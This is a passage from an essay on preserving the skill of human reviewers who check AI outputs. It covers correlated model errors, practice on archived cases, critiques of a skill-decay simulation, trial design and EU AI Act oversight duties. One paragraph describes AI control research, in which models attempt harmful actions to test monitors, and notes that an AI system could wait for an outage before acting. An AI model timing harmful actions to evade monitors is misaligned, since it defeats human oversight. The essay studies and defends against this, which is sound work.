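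The trainee has to name three measurements that would distinguish the possible causes and say what each should show. The instructor grades how good the trainee's evidence is, how restrained they are in taking disruptive action, whether they ask the right people, and whether they check that the service has recovered. A trainee who says "I do not know yet" while narrowing down the fault scores better than one who confidently restarts an important machine. The exercise is a consultant's proposal and has no results, but it tests the kind of checking that the students failed to do.

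A claims reviewer could practice on an AI summary that misstates one date in a medical record. Some of the AI reports in the exercise should be correct, or people will learn to reject all of them.

Switching to another AI system helps in an outage but may not reveal an error that both systems make. If two models were each wrong in 5 percent of cases and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about one case in 400. If they shared half their errors, both would be wrong in one case in 40. In 2025 Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. Gan and Gan point out that a human reviewer and a second model may also rely on the same incorrect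 reference material, so a person's second opinion does not always help either.

Archived cases can reveal errors that a main model and its backup share. RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* describes researchers giving a commercial AI system the same standard test as 552 human readers. A company could likewise score its main model and its backup on one set of old cases, then pick out the cases that both got wrong. Those are the best cases to give its reviewers, because only a person's judgement would catch the errors.

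Some AI safety research already produces suitable exercises. Researchers in AI control, who look for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm, have models attempt harmful actions to see whether monitors catch them. According to Gan and Gan, control methods often assume that a human who audits a successful attack will recognise it. They suggest testing this assumption repeatedly over time by giving auditors the outputs that the monitor flagged.

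Auditors would need to be very skilled to catch nearly all attacks without the automated monitor. In Gan and Gan's example, catching 99 percent of them at a 5 percent false-alarm rate takes 6.3 times the skill of staff who catch half the errors. An AI system could also wait for an outage before acting, so average performance is a poor guide to safety.

### Testing whether practice preserves skill

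A simulation published in March 2026 seems to quantify how much practice people need. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) modelled 100 people who could hand tasks to a highly capable AI. With no compulsory practice, skill settled at 0.159 on a scale from 0 to 1. It settled at 0.305 when people had to do 20 percent of their tasks without AI, and at 0.528 when they had to do 40 percent.

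The model assumes that practice preserves skill, so these results are not evidence that it does. One term in its equation raises skill by more when people do a larger share of the work themselves, and another lowers skill in proportion to the share they hand to the AI. If that share is fixed at D, skill settles at 1 − βD/(α(1 − D)), leaving out a small constant, where α is the rate of learning and β the rate of forgetting. For any positive α and β, a smaller D gives more skill until skill reaches its maximum.

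We also learn little about reviewers from the comparisons with real data. Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate in each of four fields to a single observed decline, so the model was bound to match it. One of these declines, the fall in colonoscopy detection, may not have come from lost skill. They also fitted the model to 15 countries' school mathematics scores, but those could have changed for many reasons besides technology. They call their main prediction, a sudden collapse of skill once AI passes a certain level, a hypothesis. The model also does not distinguish real work done without AI from exercises, so it could not help us choose between them even if its numbers were right.

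Gan and Gan's staggered trial of an automated checker would also provide evidence on extra training, which could consist of archived cases. Researchers would assign whole groups of teams together, because trained staff might otherwise share what they learned with colleagues in the comparison group. They would also have to account for the date of each test, since more teams get the checker as the trial goes on and the work may change over time.

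The trial would also have to be fairly large. Gan and Gan measure skill by the square of d′. For staff who catch half the errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases estimates d′ squared with a standard error of about 0.8. In Gan and Gan's example, staff without practice lose only 0.37 in one period. To detect a loss that small reliably, researchers would have to test about 75 people twice. After four periods, the loss would be about 1.2 and eight people would be enough. Comparing people who did the exercises with people who did not would take about twice as many in each group.

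There would be less reason to worry about skill loss if people's unaided performance held up although they practised less, since the skill may not fade much in that job. The same would be true if inexpensive training kept the skill up, because relying on the AI would then do less harm to readiness. As of September 2026, Gan and Gan still wrote that nobody had measured how people's unaided skill changes over the long term.

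### What the law requires of reviewers

The EU's AI Act will require people to oversee high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets credit. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware that they may rely on them too much, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan observe that the Act does not specify how reviewers should stay competent once the AI does the routine work, or how to check that they are competent to work when part of the system is unavailable.

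An employer might argue that an initial training course is enough. A regulator could answer that someone who can no longer spot the system's errors lacks the necessary competence, whatever courses they took. A yearly test on archived cases would give both sides better evidence of competence than attendance records.

Financial and health regulators require exercises mostly to make sure that services continue. EU financial firms have to test switching to backup systems, and UK banks and insurers must keep important services running within set limits through severe disruption. US hospitals that treat Medicare patients must hold two emergency exercises a year. None of these rules is specifically about AI. A bank could meet its obligations by switching to a second model without finding out whether any of its staff can still assess a loan.

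Breast screening in England comes closer to what reviewers of AI decisions would need. Readers must interpret at least 5,000 mammograms a year and also take the PERFORMS tests, which check their skill separately from live practice. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing a similar combination from the nuclear rules. Reviewers would check a minimum number of cases without AI, take a regular unaided test on cases with known answers, and work under supervision for a time if they fell below the minimum. The minimum would depend on how many errors the organisation needs people to catch, whereas the nuclear rule counts hours on shift.
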